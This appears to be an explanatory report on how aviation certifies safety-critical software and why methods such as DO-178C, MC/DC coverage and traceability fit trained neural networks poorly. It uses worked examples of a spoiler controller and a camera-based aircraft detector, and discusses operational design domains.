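# Certifying Learning-Based Automation Software for Safety and Cyber-Security

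## What does certification establish about ordinary safety-critical software?

Software is safety-critical if its misbehaviour can injure or kill people. Examples include the programs that move an airliner's control surfaces, brake a car or regulate a drug pump. A public authority must approve an airliner's design, including its software, before the airliner may carry passengers. Cars and medical devices have their own regulatory regimes. In aviation, this approval is called certification. It is the authority's formal finding that a design meets the applicable safety and security requirements. The finding is based on assurance, which consists of the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence in the system's behaviour.

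Engineers developed these certification methods for programs that people write line by line from written requirements. Manufacturers now want to install components whose behaviour comes from data, such as a neural network that detects other aircraft in camera images, and the established methods suit them poorly. The reasons are hard to understand without first knowing what the methods establish about ordinary code. Civil aviation is the best example because its rules and standards spell out each step.

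### From a hazard to an assurance level

In the United States, the starting point for certifying large aeroplanes is a short federal rule, section 25.1309. It requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure, that a hazardous one be extremely remote, and that a major one be remote. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains these terms. The circular is a means of compliance, a method the authority accepts for showing that a requirement is met, but a manufacturer may propose another.

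An invented and much simplified example is a function that raises an aircraft's ground spoilers, the panels on top of the wings, after touchdown. The raised panels remove the remaining lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. A computer raises them when both main landing-gear legs carry weight, or when the wheels spin at landing speed. The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, which systematically examines each function and how it could fail. It does this early in the design because the assessment concerns the effects on the aircraft, whichever hardware and software perform the function. If the panels stay down after landing, the aircraft needs more runway. If they rise in the last seconds of the approach, the aircraft loses lift close to the ground and may crash.

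Engineers then put each of these failure conditions into one of five classes. A condition with no safety effect may annoy passengers. A minor one slightly reduces safety margins or adds slightly to the crew's workload, and a major one reduces the margins significantly and may cause injuries. A hazardous condition greatly reduces safety margins, leaves the crew too burdened to perform its tasks reliably, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people other than the flight crew. A catastrophic condition kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. For example, a failure that keeps the spoilers down might count as major, while one that raises them in flight would count as catastrophic.

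A component's assurance level sets how rigorously the authority requires it to be developed. The level depends on the worst class of failure to which the component could contribute, and ranges from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. The spoiler software is level A. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes three industry documents that together cover the analysis from the aircraft down to the code. ARP4761A covers the safety assessment, ARP4754B covers the development of the system, and DO-178C covers its software.

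The level depends on how the software is used, so the same program can have different levels in different places. Luettig and colleagues assessed a system that identifies the devices wired to an aircraft computer from their electrical properties. They rated it level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting. Confusing one lamp colour with another had no safety effect, but driving some other device as if it were a lamp could start a fire, which they classed as catastrophic.

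### What the developer has to produce

RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-12C. The standard lists objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence that shows they have been satisfied. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the standard but does not require it. An alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and an applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

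The number of objectives depends heavily on the level. The table pairs the FAA's severity classes with the counts that Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, gives for DO-178C.

| Worst failure condition | Permitted average probability of that condition per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | 33 |
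| Hazardous | on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | on the order of 10⁻³ or less, no calculation required | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives drops steeply between levels C and D. At level D, EASA does not count the design description and the source code as part of the approved type design. According to the software firm Ansys, "with independence" means that someone other than the author of an item must verify it. Of the 71 objectives at level A, 43 concern verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*.

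For the spoilers, the developers start from the system requirement about landing-gear legs and wheels. They refine it into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then into source code. At level A, they must keep links between all four layers in both directions. Every system requirement must lead to code and test cases, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement (Zietsman, 2026). This source, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, is a preprint that promotes its own framework, but it summarises this part of the standard clearly. Code with no requirement above it counts as extraneous and is a certification finding even if it works perfectly, because nobody has analysed the hazards of a function that no requirement covers.

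Testers also write their tests from the requirements. Each requirement gives both the inputs to try and the result to expect, so a programmer's misreading of the requirement does not carry over into the test that should catch it. The developers then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. A section that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

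Under configuration control, the developer identifies every version of each requirement, source file, test and result, so that it can show that the program in the aircraft is the one that passed. For software that mechanics load into equipment already on the aircraft, EASA wants protection against corrupted or partial loads and a part number that the mechanics can verify after loading. When a manufacturer modifies approved software, it conducts a change impact analysis to work out what the modification affects and which verification it must repeat.

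### Four tests for one decision

At level A the measurement of how thoroughly the tests exercised the code takes a particular form, modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC. A condition is a true-or-false statement that does not break down into simpler ones, and a decision is an expression built out of conditions. The spoiler logic is a decision with three of them:

(A and B) or C

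where A stands for "the left leg carries weight", B for "the right leg carries weight" and C for "the wheels spin at landing speed".

Testing every combination of three conditions takes 2³ = 8 tests. Ten conditions take 1,024, and each further condition doubles the number. With three conditions, two tests, one with all of them true and one with all of them false, are enough to give each condition and the decision itself both values. But those two tests establish very little, because code that mistakenly used "A or B or C", or even just "A", would pass both.

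MC/DC sits between these extremes. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a handbook page on the subject, gives the definition: the tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, drive every decision to each outcome, give every condition each value, and show that each condition independently affects the outcome. The strict way to show the last part is to change one condition, hold the others fixed, and watch the outcome flip. For n conditions this takes at least n + 1 tests, so four will do for the spoilers:

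| Test | A | B | C | Raise the panels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | false | true | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and of tests 2 and 4 for C. Code that mistakenly uses "A or B or C" now fails test 2, and code with misplaced brackets, "A and (B or C)", fails test 4.

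Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* why aviation settled on a measure like this. They wrote about DO-178B, the previous edition, which required MC/DC only for level A. They said that nobody had found an objective way to measure software quality by testing, and that the statistical methods that work well for physical devices do not apply to software. Any conclusion drawn without testing every possible input is therefore risky, and structural coverage is one indication of how complete the testing was.

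Test 2 also shows a limit of the whole method. Suppose an aircraft touches down on its right leg alone, on a runway so wet that the wheels slide without spinning up. The pilot badly wants the panels up, but the software keeps them down, as its requirement states, and passes the test. Verification shows that the code matches its requirements, not that the requirements are right. The FAA expects developers to validate the requirements as complete and correct as part of the same assurance work, and that validation depends on people thinking carefully about situations like this one.

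### Where the figure of 10⁻⁹ belongs

The figure of less than one failure in a billion flight hours applies to a catastrophic failure condition of the system, here "the spoilers rise in flight". The authority assigns no failure probability to the software inside that system. People often mistakenly apply the figure to the software, and the table from Rapita Systems encourages this mistake by printing a "Failure rate" column directly beside the software levels.

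The number has a rather homely origin, which the FAA recounts. In the 1960s, when British officials were certifying Concorde, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Analysing every hazard in order to add up the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

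10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The values have not changed since. The FAA cautions that they are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculation meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

For hardware, engineers can calculate the probability of failure. Parts wear out and break at rates that engineers can estimate from service records, and if two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present at any time and a second component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

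A mistake in a program is present in every copy from the day of delivery and produces the same wrong output whenever the triggering inputs arrive. Installing a second computer with the same program gives no protection against the mistake, because both computers go wrong at the same moment. The FAA therefore distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. A software error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation; it may cause a failure but does not itself count as one. Exhaustive testing can find the errors in a simple device, but it is impossible or impractical for complex systems, so developers use development assurance instead, with more rigour when the possible effects are more severe.

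The safety case for the spoilers therefore combines a probability for the hardware with a record of disciplined work for the software. No one has derived a probability from such a record, and DO-178C provides no way to convert 71 satisfied objectives into an error rate. Acceptance of this arrangement rests on engineering judgement and the service record, which the FAA still considers acceptable. Fail-safe design (redundancy, separation and the rule against catastrophic single failures) also contributed much to that service record, so it does not show how much the software process contributed by itself.

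Other industries also require more rigour when the potential harm is worse. For cars, ISO 26262 sets four integrity levels, A to D, according to the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it. D is the strictest, the reverse of aviation's lettering. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. IEC 62304 governs the life cycle of medical-device software and places it in class A, B or C, with class C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury.

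### Components that come from training

Machine learning replaces part of the programmer's work with data. A neural network, the kind of model that matters most here, consists of many small arithmetic units. Each multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are inputs, such as the brightness of pixels or the outputs of earlier units. The w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable number, usually counted as a weight. To train a network that finds aircraft in pictures, developers collect images in which someone has marked every aircraft. A training program runs the network on these images, computes how far its outputs are from the marks, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Inference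 is the later use of the network on new images, with the weights fixed.

The code that performs a learned model's multiplications is ordinary software, which a developer can write, trace and test under DO-178C. But the model's behaviour depends on its weights, which no person wrote from a requirement. As a result, assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", as the FAA acknowledges in *Technical Discipline*, a web page from July 2024.

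How a component can be assured depends largely on whether its weights can still change in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. A learned component finishes training before use and stays fixed, so the manufacturer can assure that version as part of the design. The manufacturer may collect data in flight, retrain on the ground and issue an update, but each new version must go through assurance again. Learning AI keeps adapting while it operates. Nobody can qualify each version because new ones keep arising between flights, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic that may need new regulations, and nearly all current proposals cover only learned components.

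Learned components raise problems of both safety, which concerns harm from failures, errors and the environment, and security, which concerns deliberate attacks. The FAA's safety analysis includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes as external events but expressly excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. This is reasonable because attacks do not occur at a stable average rate per flight hour, and an attacker can search for the one input that triggers a hidden error. Aviation has separate security standards for such acts. Information assurance, the protection of the information a system relies on, serves both safety and security. It covers integrity (nobody has altered the weights), authenticity (the update really came from the manufacturer), availability (the camera images arrive in time) and confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they could use against the system).

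The running example is a hypothetical aircraft system with a forward-facing camera and a learned component that marks other aircraft in the image. In the first version, a mark produces a tone and a symbol on a display, and the pilot looks out and decides what to do. In a later version, the output goes straight to the autopilot, which turns the aircraft away.

Even a complex network can malfunction in only a few ways: it can miss an aircraft, report one that is not there, or place a real one wrongly. In the warning version, a miss leaves the pilot in roughly the same position as having no camera, unless the pilot has come to rely on it and stopped looking out. The FAA allows the crew's ability to notice a problem and act on it to lower the severity of a failure condition, though never as a substitute for sound design. A manufacturer might therefore plausibly argue for a classification of minor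 or major, which would require level D or C respectively. In the steering version, a false detection can turn the aircraft into the path of another, perhaps too quickly for the pilot to intervene, so a catastrophic classification is hard to avoid. This version would have to meet level A, even though its camera and network, including every weight, may be identical to those in the warning version.

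## Where do the usual methods fall short for learned software?

To certify the camera-based aircraft detector as ordinary software, its manufacturer would need the same kinds of evidence as for the spoilers, including detailed requirements, traceability, test coverage and a demonstration that the software has no unrequested functions. The manufacturer cannot produce some of this evidence for a trained network. Some of the rest is easy to produce but reveals almost nothing about the network. This may be the greater danger, because the certification file looks complete.

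### Requirements that end in examples

Developers could refine the spoiler requirement step by step into conditions about wheels and landing-gear legs, but they can't refine a system requirement like "detect every aircraft ahead" very far. An aircraft in the image may be a thin horizontal line or a single dot, darker than the cloud behind it or lighter than the hill. A programmer could write rules for some of these cases, but the rules would miss many aircraft and mistake many birds for aircraft. If adequate rules existed, the manufacturer would have coded them instead of training a model.

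Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, put this into their definition of supervised learning, which is training on examples that come with the right answer. Their report comes from a joint project in 2020 and 2021 between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops such detectors. They assume a function f that gives the correct output f(x) for every input x but is too complex to implement easily. The developers have only pairs of the form

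(x, f(x) + δ)

where δ is a small error in measuring or labelling. Training produces an approximation of f from these pairs. So the complete requirement is f itself, and nobody has it in writing. The developers know its values only for the images that someone has labelled, and even those only roughly.

A manufacturer can still write a measurable requirement for the component, such as finding 95% of aircraft within three kilometres in daylight (the numbers are invented), and testers can check it. But this requirement allows the component to miss 5% of aircraft without specifying which ones, whereas the spoiler requirement specifies the correct behaviour in every case. It also has no low-level requirements beneath it, because the labelled images have replaced them.

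This weakens the tests too, because they are no longer independent of the developers' mistakes. The same people may label both the training and test images, following the same instructions. If they overlook aircraft in haze, training pushes the network towards ignoring hazy aircraft, and the test counts the network's misses as correct. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* lists the lack of any provision for training and test data as a gap in current assurance practice.

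### Weights with no requirement above them

At level A, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. A neural network applies the same weights to every picture, so the weights that help to detect a glider also help to reject a bird. A reviewer who applied the rule on extraneous code literally could call all the weights extraneous, because none has a requirement of its own, or none of them, because together they serve the one requirement to detect aircraft. Neither answer would help the reviewer find an unwanted function.

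Developers can trace which images, training program and settings produced a given set of weights. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this as a shift in certification from the code alone towards the traceability of data. If the detector misses gliders, for example, engineers can look up how many gliders the training images contained. But a reviewer still cannot tell from this record what any single weight does.

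The lack of such links adds verification work as soon as the software is modified. When a programmer corrects one line of the spoiler software, they can follow the links between requirements, code and tests to find which verification to repeat. But if a manufacturer adds 500 pictures of gliders and retrains the detector, every weight may change. The detector may get worse at finding helicopters even though the helicopter pictures stayed the same, so the manufacturer has to check its whole behaviour again.

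Moving the network into the aircraft creates a similar problem. Developers train it offline with high-performance tools and convert it to run on a much smaller onboard processor, often rounding the weights. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that this conversion preserve the performance established in development. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that engineers can check this only after integrating the software and hardware, not on each item separately. The three work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

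### Full coverage from two tests

An invented detector with a camera of only two pixels shows what happens to structural coverage. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are the darkness of the left and right pixels, from 0 for bright sky to 1 for black. A distant aircraft darkens one pixel, and a storm cloud darkens both. The network has two units, and its fixed function f returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A, which behaves as intended, computes

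unit 1 = f(x₁ − x₂)
unit 2 = f(x₂ − x₁)
score = unit 1 + unit 2 − 0.5

and reports an aircraft if the score is above zero. Network B has the same structure, but its training went badly, and its weights make unit 1 = f(x₁) and unit 2 = f(x₂). Both networks run on exactly the same program. It reads the weights from a table, computes each unit in a loop, checks whether each sum is positive, and finally checks whether the score is positive.

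| Test | x₁, x₂ | Scene | Score of A | Score of B | A reports? | B reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | aircraft on the left | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0, 0 | clear sky | −0.5 | −0.5 | no | no |
| 3 | 0, 1 | aircraft on the right | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1, 1 | storm cloud | −0.5 | 1.5 | no | yes |

Test 1 alone runs every line of the program. Tests 1 and 2 together produce both outcomes of each check, and because each check has a single condition, they also satisfy MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C. Network B passes all three tests, yet it reports an aircraft whenever a storm cloud fills the view. If all combinations of darkness are equally likely, Network A reports an aircraft for 25% of them and Network B for 87.5%, including all of A's, so the two networks disagree on 62.5% of inputs.

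Anyone would think of the fourth test when there are only two pixels, but with a million pixels nobody can list all the situations that matter, and nobody can tell from the coverage figure that one is missing. Coverage still measures the program as intended, but the program is a general routine for multiplying and adding, and everything specific to aircraft is in the table of weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that in real networks every input exercises all the neurons (the units) to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

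The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by the French working group DEEL, warns that even where existing standards can be applied to learned components, following them may not achieve the aims of certification. For example, a developer of the two-pixel detector can fully satisfy the coverage objective and still not learn that a test is missing.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

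Researchers have tried to repair the measure by counting neurons instead of lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates, meaning that the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold. It corresponds to the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. The method searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree, while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. Since disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, nobody has to label the new inputs first.

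Neuron coverage is at least harder to satisfy than code coverage. In the DeepXplore experiments, a standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. For a different kind of data, however, the complete test set reached 100%. Later measures are more fine-grained. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes DeepGauge, which divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another group of methods measures how far a test input's pattern of activations is from the patterns in the training data.

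None of this would help with the two-pixel detector. In both networks, tests 1 to 3 make each unit active at least once and inactive at least once, so neuron coverage is complete even though the storm cloud is still untested. Unlike an unreached statement in an ordinary program, an inactive neuron also does not point to a specific omission.

Studies of whether coverage nevertheless helps to find faults in practice have had mostly discouraging results. The 2019 paper's title states its finding about robustness, the ability to keep giving correct outputs when the input changes slightly. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that sets of tests revealed. One of the measures based on distance from the training data showed no statistically significant correlation with faults for any data set or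 network. The study's overall conclusion was that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection".

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier study that compared coverage-driven testing with gradient-based testing. A gradient-based method calculates which direction of change in each pixel makes the network's output worse, then changes the pixels that way. The paper confirmed that the coverage-driven method was less effective, but it also found that retraining a network with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects found by the coverage-driven method. This suggests that the two methods find partly different defects.

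However, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found a significant positive correlation between test failures and coverage of certain "critical" pathways through a network. Because this measure covers only pathways selected for their importance, it may help engineers find faults. But aviation uses coverage to judge whether testing has been thorough enough to stop, and covering selected pathways is not enough to establish that. The debate continues in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (January 2026), which critically reviews a newer measure that works layer by layer.

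### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Network B's response to storm clouds is an unintended function. Reviewers of ordinary code find such functions by reading the code and asking which requirement each part serves, but nobody can read a large network this way. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has instead used a definition based on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions within which a component is designed and approved to work. The network's output is intended behaviour for inputs inside the ODD and unintended behaviour for inputs outside it.

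The definition has strange consequences. If the manufacturer obtained approval for daylight only, a false alarm on a clear afternoon would be intended but erroneous behaviour, while a correct detection at midnight would be unintended behaviour. Still, engineers no longer have to determine what functions are hidden in the network's weights, which nobody can do. They can at least investigate how often the network errs inside the ODD and how the system can detect that it has left the ODD.

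Engineers also expect certified software to tolerate disturbed inputs, such as readings from noisy or failing sensors. For the spoilers, the requirement states the point at which the output should change, such as a particular wheel speed, and testers try values on either side. A network also has boundaries between "aircraft" and "no aircraft", but no document specifies where they are, and an input may lie much closer to one than a person would guess.

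Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Take a single unit that receives an image of 100 by 100 pixels, so 10,000 inputs, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Now change each pixel by one hundredth of the brightness range, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. A person would hardly notice. Each pixel shifts the unit's sum by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and because all the shifts have the same sign, the total is

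10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.

If the changes were equally large but random in direction, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller. A detector can therefore pass thousands of tests with random camera noise and still fail on a faint pattern that lines up with its weights. An attacker can search for such a pattern, but dirt on a lens or an unusual texture in the clouds could also come close to one.

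### Are neural networks non-deterministic?

People also often argue that the old methods do not fit learned software because it is non-deterministic, meaning the same input may produce different outputs. In its research plan, the FAA refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature of these algorithms" and objects that current practice requires repeatable results. Zietsman likewise argues that aviation's requirements break down for AI systems because they are non-deterministic.

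The claim that learned software is non-deterministic is mostly wrong for a frozen network, and it seems to mix several different things. Some systems keep learning in service, so their response to an input can change from one day to the next, but the FAA's plan rules this out by assuming that developers have "locked" the algorithm before deployment. Training usually involves chance because it starts from random weights, so two training runs will give two different networks, but the manufacturer installs only one of them. Zietsman relies partly on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which commonly choose each next word by a weighted random draw. Developers can turn the draw off, and an image detector doesn't need one. Even an output such as "aircraft, probability 0.93" is a number that the network computes, and it will compute 0.93 again for the same image.

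Rounding is a more serious source of variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. A graphics processor that splits a long sum among many parallel units may add the parts in a different order each time, so a score very close to the threshold could fall on either side. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the operations, but that usually slows the computation somewhat.

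A frozen detector can therefore be as repeatable as the spoiler software. The difficulty is predicting its output for images that nobody has tested. With 256 shades of grey, there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of 100 by 100 pixels, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Ordinary programs can also have far too many possible inputs to test, but their requirements divide the inputs into groups. If the requirement treats all wheel speeds above a threshold alike, testers need only a few speeds from that group, and a reviewer can read the code to confirm that it treats them alike. The detector has no requirement that defines such groups, and reviewers cannot confirm that it treats any group of images alike.

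Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs of learned systems are "neither random nor unpredictable", and that such systems respond consistently to similar inputs. The outputs are not random, and their average over many images taken in the same conditions as the training data can reasonably be called predictable. The output for a particular new image cannot, as the pixel arithmetic above shows. More generally, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and report that this is considered infeasible for machine learning.

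### What the official reviews concluded

SAE International, which publishes ARP4754B, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The two bodies published the committee's gap analysis on 30 April 2021, SAE International as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), or AIR6988, and EUROCAE as *ER-022*. The analysis compared current system, software and hardware standards with the way developers build learned components.

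As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the committee found that the standards do not address specifications that consist of data, and that this undermines requirements capture, traceability and explicit design descriptions. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, which conventional verification is poorly suited to detect, and designers may be unable to explain the behaviour they do observe. The committee also raised the problem of connecting learned components to conventional ones. The autopilot's designers must decide how it should handle a detection that may be false, and the probabilities that describe the detector do not translate directly into the yes-or-no logic of conventional systems.

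EASA and Daedalean reached compatible conclusions by studying working prototypes, first a visual landing aid and then a detector of other aircraft much like the one in this running example. Cima and colleagues write that "data and code drive the function instead of code only". The projects therefore extended the development process to cover data and training, but kept the existing ARP4754A for managing system requirements at the start and verifying them at the end.

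The FAA wrote its research plan because Congress asked for one in 2018. The plan is mainly about air traffic management, but it discusses DO-178C and finds much the same gaps: complete traceability is hard to achieve, the range of typical inputs is hard to define, and nothing covers the data. It also mentions a more radical approach called Overarching Properties, in which a developer would show that the finished software has certain properties instead of showing that it went through a prescribed process.

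Accounts of the joint gap analysis differ on how far existing methods fall short. Warwick's Aviation Week article, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion that existing standards are inadequate and that new means of compliance are necessary. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that traditional methods are not sufficient "on their own". This leaves open the possibility that traditional methods could still handle most of the certification, as some certification specialists believe they can.

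### How much do existing processes already cover?

Kim Wasson of the air-taxi company Joby and Robert Voros of Merlin, which develops autonomous flight systems, are prominent among these specialists. They wrote *Deobfuscating Machine Learning Assurance and Approval* (2024). Aerospace America's *Myths busted AI systems are not inherently unsafe* reports on a panel that included them both. The panel rejected as myths the claims that all AI is non-deterministic and that certifying aircraft with AI would require a whole new set of assurance methods.

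The panellists start from the system instead of the network. Misleading information is an old problem in aviation, and engineers have long dealt with it by assessing the hazard, writing requirements and choosing an architecture that tolerates errors. Radar, too, misses targets and reports false ones. The regulations require the crew to understand how a system behaves, not how it works inside. On this view, much of the alarm about learned software comes from looking at a component in isolation and forgetting the process around it. Most of the panellists had an interest in the matter because they worked for companies that want to certify such systems, but the gap analysis also has many authors from such companies. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, who co-wrote the paper with Bezzecchi, said on the panel that the main danger of AI systems is unintended behaviour, so developers need larger sets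 of validation data.

The standards committee accepts much of this argument. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of their draft standard for learned components, states that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The draft leaves the existing system-level standards unchanged and adds guidance only for the learned part.

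*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) acknowledges fundamental incompatibilities between traditional assurance and learned software, but concludes that a low-criticality learned system can meet every objective of the current standards, given certain assumptions about how its developers work. Collins Aerospace has since used the FAA's existing procedure for novel cases to agree with the agency on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network had to meet the usual level of rigour.

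These examples are real but favourable. The Collins network is level D, where DO-178C does not require structural coverage, so one of the main difficulties does not arise. The network also replaces a conventional algorithm that was too slow to run on board. If that algorithm can supply the correct answer for any input, the developers have the function f that developers of a camera-based detector lack, and they can generate as many test cases as they like without labelling them by hand.

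For the aircraft detector, the existing system-level process works well at first. Engineers can assess the hazard of a missed or false detection without knowing anything about neural networks. For the warning version, the process may assign a level at which the manufacturer can meet the remaining objectives. For the version that steers the aircraft, the same process, applied correctly, assigns level A. DO-178C then requires low-level requirements, traceable code and meaningful coverage for the component that determines whether the aircraft turns, and the manufacturer has no way to provide them.

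## How are the conditions of approved use defined?

The manufacturer of the aircraft detector can write down the conditions in which the detector will work, even though it cannot write down the correct output for every image. Nearly all the later evidence depends on this statement of conditions. A test result such as "finds 98% of aircraft" means little unless the reader knows whether the images showed clear skies or haze. In a 2026 paper for an international meeting of aviation authorities, EASA therefore asks for evidence that a system performs safely within its "declared operational domain".

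### From the aircraft down to the network

Aircraft designers have long specified operating conditions. A flight envelope, for example, gives the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft must work properly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) extends this practice to learned components, drawing on discussions in the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee. It defines an operational domain as the specification of all foreseeable conditions in which the whole product must fulfil its missions. Engineers divide this domain among the parts of the aircraft, much as they divide up requirements, and each part's share is its operational design domain (ODD).

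The paper illustrates this with a learned component for take-off. The component covers a small part of the flight envelope, with speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little data on take-offs from below sea level to train a network, so the component's network handles only altitudes from zero upwards. Ordinary code around the network, also part of the component, has to keep inputs from below sea level from reaching it. The aircraft's users may later discover that heavy cargo aircraft take off at more than Mach 0.4, which means that operating conditions extend beyond those anyone specified.

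A network's ODD can also be wider than the operational domain. Developers may train the network on a somewhat wider range of conditions than it will meet, so that its performance does not drop at the edge of that domain.

In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, EASA uses "operational domain" for the system and "ODD" for the learned component. It asks for more detail in the ODD because developers use it to select their data. For each parameter, the ODD gives a range and a distribution (how often each value occurs). It also records dependencies between parameters, such as a shorter permitted distance in haze.

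### Deriving one from the other

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a procedure at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They applied it to PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its small neural networks replace tables of precalculated advice that are too large for aircraft computers. One network advises pilots on climbing or descending, and another on turning.

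The procedure begins with a description of the users and what they do with the system. From this, the developers define the operational domain in a table, where each row includes or excludes a condition. The table for PYCASX has 37 rows. It includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and other aeroplanes that broadcast their positions, and it excludes adverse weather.

The developers then ask which rows matter to each network. For the climb-or-descend network, latitude and longitude drop out because the geometry of an encounter is the same everywhere. Terrain drops out because a different system warns of it. The developers convert the remaining conditions into quantities that the network actually receives. It never receives the altitude of either aircraft, only the difference between them. If each can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute and the network looks 60 seconds ahead, the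 largest difference that still matters is

2 × 5,000 feet per minute × 1 minute = 10,000 feet.

The operational domain's range of 10,000 to 66,000 feet thus becomes −10,000 to 10,000 feet in the ODD. Finally, the developers look for conditions that matter only at this level. They added GPS error to the ODD after examining the sensors, and they added the pilot's reaction time after consulting a diagram of everything involved in an encounter. The finished ODD has 16 rows.

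Two of those rows contain assumptions that are easy to miss. The GPS error is set to zero and, following earlier research, so is the reaction time. Taken literally, a reaction time of zero puts every human pilot outside the ODD. Werner and colleagues also left most of the distributions blank because these depend on data still to be collected. Their work demonstrates a procedure, and a manufacturer would need to replace these values before anyone could approve the result.

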